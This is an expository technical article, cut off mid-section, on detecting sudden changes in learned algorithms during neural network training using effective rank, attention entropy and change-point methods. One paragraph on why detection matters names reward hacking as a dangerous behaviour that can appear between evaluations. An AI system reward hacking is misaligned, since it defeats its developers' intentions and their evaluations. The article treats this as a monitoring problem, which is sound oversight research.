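# Detecting phase transitions in learned algorithms during neural network training

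## Checkpoints, learned algorithms and the meanings of "phase transition"

A neural network can change how it solves a task partway through training, sometimes within a few steps. Researchers look for such changes by saving copies of the network as it trains and computing summary numbers on each copy. The main ones are effective rank, which measures roughly how many independent directions a set of weights or activations spreads over, and attention entropy, which measures how widely a network's attention spreads over its input. A jump in one of these numbers may mean that the network has begun to compute its answers in a new way, but it may also have a more mundane cause. Researchers tend to call the event a "phase transition" in either case, so the term needs to be clarified first.

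### Training and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights: thousands in a toy network, hundreds of billions in a large language model. Training sets them by gradient descent. At each step the network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function turns its errors into a single number. For a network that predicts text this is usually the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over the batch. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a change of weights raises the loss fastest, and the optimizer moves the weights a small distance the other way:

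$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w) - \eta \lambda w$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so weights that do nothing to reduce the loss shrink toward zero. Most experiments use the Adam optimizer or a variant of it, which also rescales the gradient separately for each weight.

Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the examples used for training, and test accuracy is the share on examples held back. A wide gap between them means the network has memorized rather than generalized. Some experiments draw a new batch from an unlimited supply at every step. Training and test loss then essentially coincide, as Gopalani and Hu (2025) note of their own set-up in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*

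A random seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. Training with the same code and data but another seed gives a different network, which may solve the task differently, so a pattern from one run is weak evidence.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one training step. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic saved dozens of checkpoints for each architecture they trained in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Checkpoints don't show what happened between them. If they are 10,000 steps apart, a change that took 5,000 steps and one that took 50 can look identical.

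### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks studied in this field are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or the symbols of an artificial task) and gives each one a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The vector at a given layer and position is called a representation.

Each layer contains several attention heads. For every position $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and for every position $j$ a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. It compares query with key and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

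$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights are positive and, for each $i$, sum to one. The head averages the value vectors with these weights and passes the result, through a further matrix, into the representation at $i$. In language models a mask restricts $j$ to the current position and earlier ones. The whole table of weights is the head's attention map. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, point out that attention is the only mechanism in a transformer that mixes information between tokens, which makes these maps a natural place to look for a change of method.

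The MLP block follows attention and is a small two-layer network that processes each position separately. The attention heads and the MLP add their outputs to the existing representation. A final matrix converts the representation at the last position into logits, one score for each possible next token. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### One algorithm and not another

Suppose a network must return the largest of three numbers, but every training example lists its numbers in ascending order, such as 2, 5, 7 or 1, 3, 8. The network could fit this data perfectly by copying the last number or by comparing all three and copying the largest. Both procedures have the same training loss, so nobody could tell from the loss which one the network had learned. Given 7, 2, 5, however, the first procedure returns 5 and the second returns 7.

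Unusual inputs are one way to find out which procedure a network uses. Another is to examine the network's internals. A copying network could keep its attention on the last position whatever the numbers are, while a comparing network's attention would have to depend on them. A third is intervention, a deliberate change to weights, activations or training. For example, replacing the representation of the middle number with that of a 9 does not change the copying network's answer. The learned algorithm is the procedure that these methods establish, which a good score alone does not do.

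Even a perfect score on every possible input may not show which algorithm a network has learned. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 59, which wraps around as hours do on a clock face. The networks often placed the numbers on circles. Some then added the angles of the two inputs (the Clock algorithm), while others averaged the two points and worked out which slice of the disc the midpoint fell in (the Pizza algorithm). Under Pizza, but not Clock, the correct answer's logit depends on how far apart the inputs are, because it carries an extra factor of $|\cos(\pi k (a-b)/59)|$ for inputs $a$ and $b$ on a circle with frequency $k$. Small changes in the settings or the initial weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and many networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel.

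*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses a looser standard. It assigns an algorithm to a network when a formula written in advance reproduces the network's predictions. This standard is far easier to apply at every checkpoint, but different mechanisms can produce the same predictions.

### Four recurring phenomena

Grokking is generalization that comes long after a network has memorized its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI named it in *Grokking* (2022). In some of their runs, the test loss fell for a second time tens of thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) after the training loss became very small. The grokking onset is the first step at which test accuracy passes a stated threshold, such as 95% or 99%, so it depends on the choice of threshold.

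A loss plateau is a long stretch of training in which the loss barely falls, followed by a sharp drop. Training and test loss can stay high and then fall together, so a plateau does not require a gap between them. The network has usually learned something during the plateau. Gopalani and Hu found that it often already solves the easy part of the task, such as the one output that only needs copying.

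An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" and the current token is "Mrs", the head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came before it, and the induction head attends to the position whose record matches the current token. Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help. To qualify, a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit.

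An attention sink is the tendency of many attention heads to attend to the first token regardless of content. Barbero and colleagues found that Llama 405B puts almost 80% of its attention there in a typical prompt. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, gives the usual explanation, which is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. In one Gemma 7B head that Barbero and colleagues examined, the first token also had the smallest value vector, so attending to it did almost nothing. They argue that this is useful because it stops a deep network from blending its tokens' representations together. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks form during pretraining, even in small models, but do not form in models of up to a billion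 parameters when a function without the sum-to-one rule replaces softmax. Sinks make attention entropy harder to interpret, because a head that settles on the first token has low entropy whether or not it has learned anything about the task.

### Four senses of "phase transition"

The term "phase transition" comes from physics. Water expands slowly as it warms, and at its boiling point its density drops abruptly. Density is the order parameter, a quantity whose value indicates the system's phase, and temperature is the control parameter. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues use this example in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) and add that finding a suitable order parameter takes much intuition and prior understanding.

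In the strict sense, a phase transition is a point where the order parameter is a non-analytic function of the control parameter. The curve has a jump, a corner or a similar break there, and no single power series describes it on both sides. In ordinary models of matter, such a break appears only in the limit of an infinitely large system, because the curves for a finite number of particles are smooth. Yet real water boils, even though it contains finitely many molecules. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021) argue in *Becoming large, becoming infinite* that physics can correctly represent transitions in large finite systems as "incipient singularities".

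A training run does not obviously meet this standard. The state of a network at step 10,000 depends on the whole path that led there, so the step number is a strange sort of temperature, and one network of fixed size offers no limit to take. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, separate the sudden changes that people see in training, whose formal status they call elusive, from transitions in the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data. There the control parameter is the number $n$ of training samples. Each region $\alpha$ of the space of weights has a free energy of about

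$$F_\alpha(n) \approx n L_\alpha + \lambda_\alpha \log n + c_\alpha$$

where $L_\alpha$ is the lowest loss in the region, $\lambda_\alpha$ measures the complexity of the solution found there, and $c_\alpha$ is roughly constant. The posterior concentrates where the free energy is lowest. With few samples, a simple solution with a mediocre loss can win. As $n$ grows the loss term takes over, and a more complex solution with a lower loss overtakes it. The minimum of two smooth curves has a corner where they cross, and that corner is the transition. Chen and colleagues conjecture that transitions of this kind stand behind the sudden changes in training. Their evidence comes from one toy model.

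Other uses of the term are looser. Arnold and colleagues themselves define it as any sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour as a control parameter varies, and they treat training time as the parameter. Many writers mean a sharp change in the loss, usually a drop. The "phase change" of Olsson and colleagues is visible as a bump in the training loss. Others mean a jump in an internal measure. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026), a study of image classifiers, counts changes from one epoch to the next in how well the representations separate the classes, and explicitly distinguishes these from grokking.

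Other researchers use the term for a switch from one algorithm to another, which doesn't always happen during training. Zhong and colleagues use "algorithmic phase transitions" to describe changes between networks trained separately with different widths or attention strengths. *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* (2023) follows switches between three algorithms for summing absolute values during training, but it uses hand-picked boundaries to separate the algorithms.

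### Why one jump does not imply another

Loss, measure and algorithm can each change without the others, but they sometimes change together. In Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, a network that fills in missing entries of a matrix switches from copying its input to computing the missing entries as the loss drops.

The loss can drop sharply without the network learning a new algorithm. This often happens when the learning rate is cut, because smaller steps let the network settle more precisely into the same solution. Internal measures can also change gradually when the loss drops suddenly. In Gopalani and Hu's runs, the share of attention on the relevant tokens rose gradually and was already rising during the plateau. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, similarly describes the visible jump in grokking as "a delayed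 readout of a slow internal change".

An algorithm can change while the loss hardly moves. The network trained on ascending lists could switch from copying to comparing without lowering its training loss. Park and colleagues observed something close to this in transformers trained to continue sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Such a network can either estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence it is given or recall the training chains that best match it. In some runs, recall slowly replaced estimation. The training loss fell only slowly, while predictions for unfamiliar chains became much worse.

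The change may also not show up in the part of the network being measured. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) tracked a two-layer transformer as it learned to label images. It first matched images to examples in its context, and later relied on associations stored in its weights, using the context only to narrow the choice of label. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. The new strategy reused the second layer's induction heads, which remained in place, while the first layer's heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. A measure computed on the second layer's weights would have shown little change.

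A measure can jump when the algorithm has not changed, and this case causes the most trouble. Arnold and colleagues give an example in which the algorithm could not have changed, because the weights were fixed. They gave bare integers to models from Pythia, a suite of 16 language models released in 2023, and measured how quickly the distribution of output text shifted as the integer rose. This rate had a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is the tokenizer, which encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and larger ones as two; models with other tokenizers had no peak there. Internal measures are no more reliable than this output measure. Weight decay can shrink directions in a weight matrix that no input uses, which lowers the matrix's effective rank without changing any output.

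### Why detection matters

Olsson and colleagues argued that studying abrupt changes matters for safety because, if abilities can form suddenly, so can undesired or dangerous behaviour. Their example is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Thorough evaluations take time and money, so developers run them at intervals. If an ability forms between two evaluations, developers won't notice it until the later one, and they may miss it even then if that evaluation doesn't test for it. A signal that took little enough computation to measure at every checkpoint would give developers a better idea of when to run an evaluation.

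The signal should also work when researchers don't know what to expect. Gopalani and Hu could measure attention on the relevant tokens because they knew which tokens were relevant, but nobody knows this for most of what a large language model does. Arnold and colleagues warn that quantities chosen by hand can miss transitions or create spurious ones. Researchers can compute effective rank and attention entropy on any transformer without knowing the task, because both depend only on how evenly a set of numbers is spread out. However, a jump in either one doesn't show what has changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends building a reduced model of how the tracked quantities evolve, then testing it by intervention.

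## How effective rank and attention entropy are computed

Effective rank and attention entropy both start from a list of shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that sum to one. The entropy of the list is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

with $0 \ln 0$ counted as 0. Entropy is 0 when one share takes everything and $\ln n$ when all shares are equal. Its exponential is easier to read because it works as a count: two equal shares give 2, ten equal shares give 10, and ten unequal shares give something less than 10. An attention head's weights are already a list of this kind. A matrix is not, so effective rank needs a way of turning a matrix into shares, and researchers use more than one.

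### Singular values and the covariance spectrum

Every matrix $A$ has a singular value decomposition,

$$A = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$$

in which the vectors $u_k$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so do the vectors $v_k$. The numbers $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq 0$ are the singular values, and the whole list is the matrix's spectrum. Multiplying an input by $A$ stretches the input's component along $v_k$ by the factor $\sigma_k$ and points the result along $u_k$. The ordinary rank is the number of singular values above zero. It is of little use for a trained network, because training almost never brings a singular value to exactly zero, and rounding errors can make a true zero look positive.

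Representations need one more step. A researcher runs the network on $N$ probe inputs and stacks the resulting vectors, each of length $d$, as the rows of a matrix $Z$. Subtracting the average row from every row gives the centered matrix $Z_c$, and the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} Z_c^\top Z_c$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the covariance matrix are the variances of the representations along a set of perpendicular directions. They equal $\sigma_k^2 / N$, where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of $Z_c$. Much of the confusion about effective rank arises because the eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, not to the singular values themselves.

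### One spectrum, several numbers

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of rank that varies continuously, so that standard numerical methods could minimize it. They divided each singular value by the sum of all of them and took the exponential of the entropy:

$$\mathrm{erank}(A) = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

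The result lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, which it reaches only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. In a tutorial on effective dimensionality, Del Giudice (2020) describes such measures as replacing correlated variables with an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions, all with the same variance.

A data matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 has shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy of these shares is 1.21, so the effective rank under Roy and Vetterli's definition is about 3.36. Applying the same definition to the covariance matrix uses the squared values 16, 4, 1 and 1. The shares become about 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05, and the effective rank falls to 2.28.

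For representations, reading effective rank as a count of "significant dimensions" is better justified when it is computed from squared singular values. Roy and Vetterli based that reading on a 1960 theorem by L. L. Campbell about how many coefficients are needed to approximate products of random vectors, and the theorem uses shares of variance.

Three other summaries of a spectrum are common. The participation ratio and stable rank use the squared singular values. Normalized spectral entropy divides the spectrum's entropy by the maximum possible entropy, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

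| Measure | Formula | Value for 4, 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | number of $\sigma_k > 0$ | 4 |
| Effective rank from the values | $\exp H(p)$, $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$ | 3.36 |
| Effective rank from the squares | $\exp H(p)$, $p_k = \sigma_k^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ | 2.28 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum_k \sigma_k^2)^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^4$ | 1.77 |
| Stable rank | $\sum_k \sigma_k^2 / \sigma_1^2$ | 1.38 |
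| Normalized spectral entropy from the values | $H(p) / \ln 4$ | 0.88 |
| Normalized spectral entropy from the squares | $H(p) / \ln 4$ | 0.59 |

The measures differ mainly in how much weight they give to small singular values. Stable rank is one divided by the largest share, so it ignores how the rest is distributed. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026), a study of language representations, describes stable rank as less sensitive than effective rank to outlying singular values. This is true of very small values, but a single very large one pushes stable rank toward its minimum of 1.

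Papers use both "RankMe" and "effective rank" for two different formulas, one based on singular values and the other on their squares. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed effective rank as a way to judge image representations without labels, and computed it from the singular values. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) also reports "RankMe", but computes it from covariance eigenvalues, and therefore from the squares. *Predict and Reconstruct* uses "effective rank" for the unsquared version, while *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) uses it for the squared version.

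Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, calls the exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values a "participation ratio". *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) uses that name for the usual formula and reports the exponential of entropy alongside it. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) bases its "hard spectral rank" on the usual participation ratio. For the singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, "RankMe" can be 3.36 or 2.28, and "participation ratio" can be 2.28 or 1.77, depending on the definition.

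The gap can be far wider in a real network. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) computed both measures on the same 1,024-dimensional intermediate-layer representations. The original RankMe gave 120.13, while the effective rank of the covariance gave 1.06. This can happen, for example, if one singular value is 1 and a thousand others are 0.001. The small values make up half of the sum, and the effective rank is 63. After squaring, they make up about a thousandth of the sum, and the effective rank is 1.01. A covariance effective rank of 1.06 is already close to the minimum of 1, so a researcher who tracked only that number could miss a large change in the remaining directions.

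### Weights, representations and head outputs

Researchers apply these formulas to three kinds of object. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) applies them to weight matrices, using unsquared singular values. This requires no probe inputs, so the result depends only on the checkpoint. The result also reflects directions that no real input uses, so weight decay alone can lower it. An untrained matrix is a useful baseline because it also falls short of the maximum. In one of the paper's networks, the random first-layer matrix had an effective rank of 114.6 out of a possible 128.

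Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure representations instead. They compute the covariance of the activations in the layer just before the output, over a set of probe inputs, and divide the entropy of its eigenvalues by $\ln d$. They warn that this measure is not interchangeable with the "spectral entropy" in earlier work on grokking, which refers to the spectrum of the weights, because a network can reorganize its representations without a proportional change in its weight spectra. The spectrum of the representations depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

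Xu measures the output of one attention head at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences of 256 tokens. In each sequence, a random token A is followed by a random token B, and A appears again at the end. Xu collects the head's output at the second A from every sequence and computes the effective rank of the resulting 2,000 rows from their squared singular values. A high value means that the outputs vary in many directions, but it does not show what the head does. An induction head would copy B, and a head that attends to its own position would copy A. Because A and B are both random, either head could produce widely varied outputs. Xu therefore also compares each head's attention to particular positions with what uniform attention would give.

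None of these measures depends on orientation. Roy and Vetterli proved that rotating a matrix's outputs, or multiplying the whole matrix by a nonzero constant, does not change its effective rank. Rotation invariance is often helpful when comparing networks. For example, Mehendale and Chopra found that small networks trained on the same addition task from different seeds had the same hidden representation up to a rotation. A measure that changed under rotation would have made these matching solutions look different.

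Quite different solutions can have the same spectrum. Shuffling the rows of a network's final matrix shuffles its answers, so that it might output 12 wherever it used to output 7, but every singular value stays the same. Similarly, if a network's representations place the numbers 0 to 58 evenly around a circle, the covariance is the same whether the numbers go round in order or in steps of five, because covariance depends on where the points are and not on which number is at each point. The spectrum of such a circle also can't distinguish the Clock and Pizza algorithms of Zhong and colleagues, which differ in what the network does with the circle afterwards. Nor does a spectrum show which directions the answers depend on, so researchers have to remove directions and see whether the accuracy or the outputs change.

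### Choices that move the number

Centering, which subtracts the average vector from every representation, is one such choice. If the average vector is large, the uncentered matrix has one dominant direction even when the differences between inputs spread over hundreds of others. An uncentered measure can fall during training just because the average vector has grown. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* notes that the hidden states of language models have large means. In its example, however, centering only raised RankMe from 120.13 to 121.24, so squaring mattered far more than centering.

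The dimensionality also generally depends on which average one subtracts. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes subtracting each neuron's average over the inputs from subtracting each input's average over the neurons.

Effective rank depends on the probe inputs because a network's activations can vary in many directions on one kind of input and in few on another. Garrido and colleagues found that effective rank fell by around 50% when they moved from the training images to other datasets, while the number of singular values above a small threshold hardly changed. They suggest that some features appear less often in the new images, which shrinks the corresponding singular values without reducing them to zero.

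Effective rank cannot exceed $N - 1$ when it is computed from $N$ probe inputs, because after centering they span at most $N - 1$ directions. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* computes its spectra from 28 average vectors, one for each emotion label, so none of its values can exceed 27, however wide the model is. Truong and colleagues require more probe inputs than dimensions.

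Well below the ceiling, small samples still bias the result downward. For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derived the size of the bias under simplifying assumptions. If a researcher samples $P$ inputs and $Q$ neurons from a much larger system whose true participation ratio is $\gamma$, the usual estimate $\hat\gamma$ satisfies approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\hat\gamma}\right] \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

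A researcher can record every neuron in an artificial network, so the main problem is the limited number of inputs. With 100 inputs, a true value of 1,000 would be estimated at about 91 and a true value of 100 at about 50. If the true value made this tenfold fall during training, the estimate would fall by less than half.

The bias arises because the usual formula includes products in which the same input or neuron appears twice. Chun and colleagues remove it by averaging only products whose inputs and neurons are all different. In artificial data with a true dimensionality of 50, their estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. They also tested it on Llama 3 with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was much too low at every layer, but it kept the overall shape of the curve across layers. This suggests that measuring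 checkpoints on one fixed probe set can still show a real rise or fall in dimensionality, even if the absolute values are unreliable. Changing the size of the probe set partway through the series could by itself create a jump in the estimate.

This correction does not directly apply to entropy-based effective rank. A simpler safeguard is to increase the sample size until the estimate stabilizes. For 2,048-dimensional image representations, Garrido and colleagues found that 10,000 images gave more than 95% of the final value, and they used 25,600. Entropy-based rank stabilized more slowly than a thresholded count.

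The choice of layer and token position affects what is measured. Li and colleagues take the last token's representation from each of 15,000 text sequences, usually at the last layer, to measure how much whole contexts differ. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) puts the representations of all the tokens in one prompt into a matrix, without centering, to measure how much tokens differ within that prompt. Either measure could change while the other stayed the same.

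Numerical precision matters mostly when values are very small. Garrido and colleagues add a tiny constant to each share to keep the logarithm stable. Xu had to use 32-bit numbers for the earliest checkpoints of Pythia 1B because some attention values were too small for the 16-bit format, and the ratios used to classify heads became undefined.

### A few very large activations

Some transformers have a few activations that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, and these can dominate any measure based on squared lengths. *BERT Busters* (2021) found such outlier dimensions in six BERT-family models and four other transformers, and reported that they emerge early in training. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) showed that they can distort similarity measurements so much that removing just one to five dominant dimensions made a completely different set of token pairs look similar.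 *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes outlier features, which are large at most positions in a sequence, from massive activations, which are not, and argues that outlier features do not explain massive activations.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one long token vector is enough to force a low effective rank. Let $x_0$ be the first token's representation, with squared length $M$, and let $R$ be the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens. The largest squared singular value is the most squared length that the tokens can have along any single direction. Along the direction of $x_0$, the first token contributes all of $M$, and the others contribute whatever part of $R$ happens to lie along it. If that part is $\alpha R$, then

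$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R$$

The largest share is therefore at least $(M + \alpha R)/(M + R)$, which caps the entropy. For example, if the first token in a 100-token prompt holds 99% of the total squared length, the effective rank computed from the squares cannot exceed 1.11, whatever the other 99 tokens contain.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed this in six real models. Entropy dropped at the layers where the length of the first token's activation vector grew by a factor of a thousand or more. When they removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, so the large activation was causing the drop. In two Pythia models, the large activation, low entropy and attention sinks appeared together at around step 1,000 of training. Someone who saw only the fall in entropy might conclude that the model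 had begun to compress all its tokens, when most of the fall came from one of them.

A layer can also retain information when its effective rank is low. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) counted how many principal components, the directions of greatest variance, were needed to explain up to 95% of the variance at each layer. The middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia needed very few, but simple linear classifiers could still identify grammatical features such as tense and number from those layers with high accuracy. The drop in the number of components coincided with extreme activations. The largest activation reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, which had no such drop.

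The Llama result seems to conflict with the large first-token activation that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in LLaMA3 8B. A likely reason is that Li and Subramani measured at chosen words, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues included the token that marks the beginning of the text.

Rescaling the token vectors can make the measure useful again. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* rescaled every token vector to the same root-mean-square size, which raised the covariance effective rank at the intermediate layer from 1.06 to 308.96. This stops a few long token vectors from dominating, but it does much less about a dimension that is large in every token, because it doesn't change the proportions between a vector's entries. Scaling each dimension to the same variance would fix that too, but the paper does not do this because differences in variance between dimensions are part of what the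 measure is meant to capture.

### Attention entropy

Attention entropy needs no singular values. For a head with weights $\alpha_{ij}$ from position $i$ to position $j$, the entropy at $i$ is

$$H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, average the attention entropy $H_i$ over positions, heads and examples. The exponential of $H_i$ is roughly the number of tokens the head attends to. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, instead use the sum of squared attention weights, which they call the inverse participation ratio. If a head spreads its attention evenly over four tokens, this sum is 1/4, and its reciprocal is the number of tokens.

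Averaging a head's entropies over inputs can give a different result from averaging its attention maps and then computing the entropy. Suppose a head puts all its attention on token 1 for one input and on token 2 for another. Each entropy is 0, so their average is 0. Averaging the two attention maps first gives weights of 1/2 and 1/2, whose entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The entropy of the average is never lower than the average of the entropies, and the two are equal only when the head attends in the same way for every input.

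Comparing the usual average of entropies with the entropy of the average attention map can therefore help distinguish the two ways to return the largest of three numbers. A network that always copies the last number could keep its attention fixed there, so both measures would be 0. A network that puts all its attention on whichever number is largest also has an average entropy of 0, but if each position holds the largest number equally often, the entropy of its average map is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The comparison is less helpful in ordinary text, where the relevant token can be anywhere, so the averaged map is spread out even when the head follows a simple rule.

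Causal masking lowers the maximum attention entropy at early positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so its entropy is 0, and the token at position $i$ can reach at most $\ln i$. In a context of 1,024 tokens, a head that attends uniformly to all unmasked tokens has an average entropy of about 5.94, compared with $\ln 1024 \approx 6.93$ without the mask. Doubling the context raises the maximum average by about 0.69, so changing the context length during training can make entropy jump even if the weights stay the same.

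Dividing each $H_i$ by $\ln i$ gives every position the same maximum, but it can make a head's score change with position even when its behavior doesn't. A head that always attends evenly to the last four tokens has an entropy of $\ln 4$ at every position from the fourth onward, but its score after division falls from 0.5 at position 16 to 0.2 at position 1,024.

Averaging entropy over heads can hide changes in individual heads. Suppose two heads can each see 16 tokens. Their average entropy is 1.39 whether one attends to a single token and the other attends evenly to all 16, or both attend evenly to four tokens. A single head affects the average less in models with more heads. Pythia 1B has 128 heads, and if one of them went from uniform attention over 256 tokens to a single token, the average over all heads would fall by only 0.04. To find a small circuit, researchers need the entropy of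 each head separately.

### Entropy collapse and useful sharpening

Low attention entropy can be a sign of unstable training. Zhai and colleagues use the term "entropy collapse" for the pathologically concentrated attention that accompanies this instability. In a Vision Transformer, which classifies images, sharp dips in attention entropy coincided with oscillations in the loss. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to nearly zero in all the attention layers they tracked and training diverged.

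They tested the connection by multiplying all attention scores by ten partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy dropped to near zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy dropped less and the network recovered, though it ended with lower accuracy than an undisturbed run. Consistent with this difference, the curvature of the loss crossed the threshold for stable training only after the early intervention. This is good evidence that overly large attention scores can destabilize training, but it does not isolate entropy as the cause, because the intervention also makes the scores ten times more sensitive to later changes in the weights.

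Zhai and colleagues proved a lower bound on attention entropy that shrinks exponentially as the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices grows, which explains why entropy can fall so fast. Larger scores sharpen attention even if the tokens stay in the same order. For two tokens whose scores differ by 1, the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27 and the entropy is 0.58. Multiplying both scores by ten reduces the entropy to 0.0005 without changing which token gets more attention.

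Attention entropy can fall without a fall in the effective rank of the representations, so entropy collapse is different from rank collapse, in which all tokens end up with nearly the same representation. For example, if every token attends only to itself, entropy is zero but the tokens stay distinct. Uniform attention without a causal mask has the highest possible entropy, but every position receives the same average, so the head's output has rank one.

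Tasks often require attention to sharpen. A head that records the previous token has to put nearly all its weight on one position, so its entropy should fall as it learns. The entropy value alone is not enough to distinguish this useful sharpening from a collapse. Giorlandino and Goldt show that a transformer can have very low attention entropy before training if its initial query and key weights are too large. Its heads then attend to a few arbitrary tokens, and the deep networks they initialized this way failed to train.

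Other evidence is more useful for telling collapse from useful sharpening. The kind of collapse Zhai and colleagues describe tends to affect many heads at once and to come with an oscillating or diverging loss. Useful sharpening should focus attention on the tokens that matter for the answer and follow them when they move. A researcher can check whether those tokens matter by blocking a head's attention to the token it attends to most. If the predictions stay the same, the drop in entropy is poor evidence that the head has learned part of a new algorithm.

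## Locating a transition in a series of checkpoints

Computing a measure at every checkpoint gives a list of numbers. To say that a transition happened at step 6,000, a researcher needs a rule for picking a step from that list. The common rules can pick different steps for the same curve, and most of them will also identify a transition in a curve that changes smoothly.

### Fixed thresholds and steepest slopes

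The simplest rule dates a transition to the first checkpoint at which the measure passes a fixed value. Grokking onset is dated this way. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the same rule to date convergence, with a threshold slightly below the highest accuracy in each task: 0.9 for modular addition, 0.97 for handwritten digits and 0.6 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

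A threshold works well if the curve crosses it quickly. If accuracy goes from 5% to 99% within 100 steps, any threshold in between gives nearly the same transition step. If the same rise is spread evenly over 10,000 steps, thresholds of 50% and 95% give transition steps almost 4,800 apart. Reporting results for two or three thresholds therefore shows how abrupt a change was and takes little extra work. This matters most when researchers ask whether a measure falls before or after grokking onset, because the choice of thresholds for the measure and for onset can determine the answer. Noise is a smaller problem, since a researcher can require the measure to stay past the threshold for several checkpoints.

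Another rule smooths the curve and takes the point where it changes fastest as the transition. This needs no threshold, but it assumes there was one main change. Even a slow drift with a slight bend has a steepest point, so the rule reports a transition for almost any curve. Smoothing is necessary because taking differences between neighboring checkpoints magnifies noise, but it also distorts the result. Averaging over a window of 2,000 steps turns an instant jump into a ramp 2,000 steps long and can erase a brief dip.

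### Change-point tests

A change-point test compares two descriptions of a series of values $m_1, \dots, m_n$. One is a single constant level. The other is one level up to checkpoint $k$ and a different level after it. Allowing the second level reduces the total squared error by

$$G(k) = \frac{k(n-k)}{n}\left(\bar m_{1..k} - \bar m_{k+1..n}\right)^2$$

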